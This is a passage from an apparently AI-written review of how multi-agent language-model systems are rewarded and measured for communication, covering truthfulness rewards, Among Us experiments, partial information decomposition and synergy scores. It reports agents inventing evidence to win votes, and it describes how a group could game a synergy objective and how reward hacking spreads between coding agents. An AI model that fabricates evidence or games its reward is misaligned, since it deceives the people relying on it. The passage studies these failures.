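Chen and colleagues close this loophole by rewarding only true statements that the speaker has evidence for. They also calculate what a perfect reasoner would conclude from a message, whereas Sarkar and colleagues ask the actual listener. Persuasive wording therefore earns no reward, but the speaker gets the full reward for a message even if the listener ignores it. Chen and colleagues therefore need a separate reward for using information. Their reward for questions has a similar weakness because it depends on what a truthful reply would be worth, so the agent can earn it even if no reply comes.

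Other problems in the Among Us experiments came from agents adapting to each other. When all the crewmates learned together, they sometimes stopped speaking. Only the imposter spoke, so the crewmates voted it out. This worked almost perfectly against the first imposters, even though the crewmates' message count was zero, because silence identified a player as a crewmate. The convention would fail against an imposter that also kept quiet. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by freezing one crewmate, which in effect builds a test with an unfamiliar partner into training.

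Their agents also drifted from English into random tokens when the penalty for departing from the original model was too weak. Pairing a trained agent with a copy of the original model would be an easy test for this drift. Agents that invent their own symbols can't be tested this way, because they have no original model that already knows their language.

### Measuring coordination without messages

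Some researchers measure how well a group coordinates instead of examining its messages. Partial information decomposition splits the information that several agents' actions provide about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. Information is redundant if each agent's action provides it separately, unique if only one agent's action does, and synergistic if it is available only from the actions combined. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a prize is behind the left door if the coins match and the right door if they don't. Neither coin alone gives any information about where the prize is, but the two together give 1 bit, all of it synergistic.

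Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied this to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents whose guesses had to add up to a hidden number. The agents couldn't send messages or see each other's guesses, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. One of the scores was

S = I(V_t; V_t+1) − Σ I(X_k,t; V_t+1)

where V_t is the group's error in round t and X_k,t is agent k's contribution. A positive score means that the group's error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions do when added up. The sum counts shared information several times, so redundancy can make S negative even if there is synergy.

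Riedl compared the scores with two null models. One shuffles which agent made which guess, which removes stable roles. The other shifts each agent's guesses in time, which keeps that agent's own pattern but breaks its alignment with the others. Across 600 groups, synergy was above its null level under all three prompts tested. But only 3.5% of groups passed the 5% significance threshold individually, fewer than would pass by chance in a well-calibrated test. The score is therefore of little use for judging a single team.

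The prompts changed how the agents coordinated without significantly changing how often they succeeded. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, though the combination did. Since the agents had no channel, their synergy can't have come from messages. They were all reacting to the same feedback, so the synergy score also needs a baseline without a channel before it can count as evidence of communication.

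In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that a group's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter to the task. They acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine which parts, target, timescale or measure of redundancy to use, which leaves room for selective reporting. They also note that S can be used as a training objective to learn which group-level variable to track. If someone trained the agents themselves on S, the group could in principle raise it by making its error predictable instead of small.

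### Has anyone observed gaming?

No published study appears to have shown language-model agents gaming a communication metric they were trained on. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because few researchers have trained agents this way. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, finds that explicit credit for individual messages is the rarest training signal among the methods it compares. One of those methods rewards messages for resolving a debate, which discourages agents from earning reward through length alone.

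*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies the related question of how exploits spread from one coding agent to another, but the agents exploit the score for the coding task rather than a communication metric.

The invented evidence in Among Us comes closest to gaming, but whether it counts depends on the goal. The crewmates won more games, so the reward worked if the goal was just to find the imposter, but failed if the goal included honest discussion. Sarkar and colleagues consider the behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game.

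They compared crewmates with and without the speaking reward, which doesn't show what happens as the reward's weight increases. Their game would suit an experiment that varies the weight. Many statements are about who was in which room, so a program could check them against the game's log and plot the share that were true next to the win rate at each weight.
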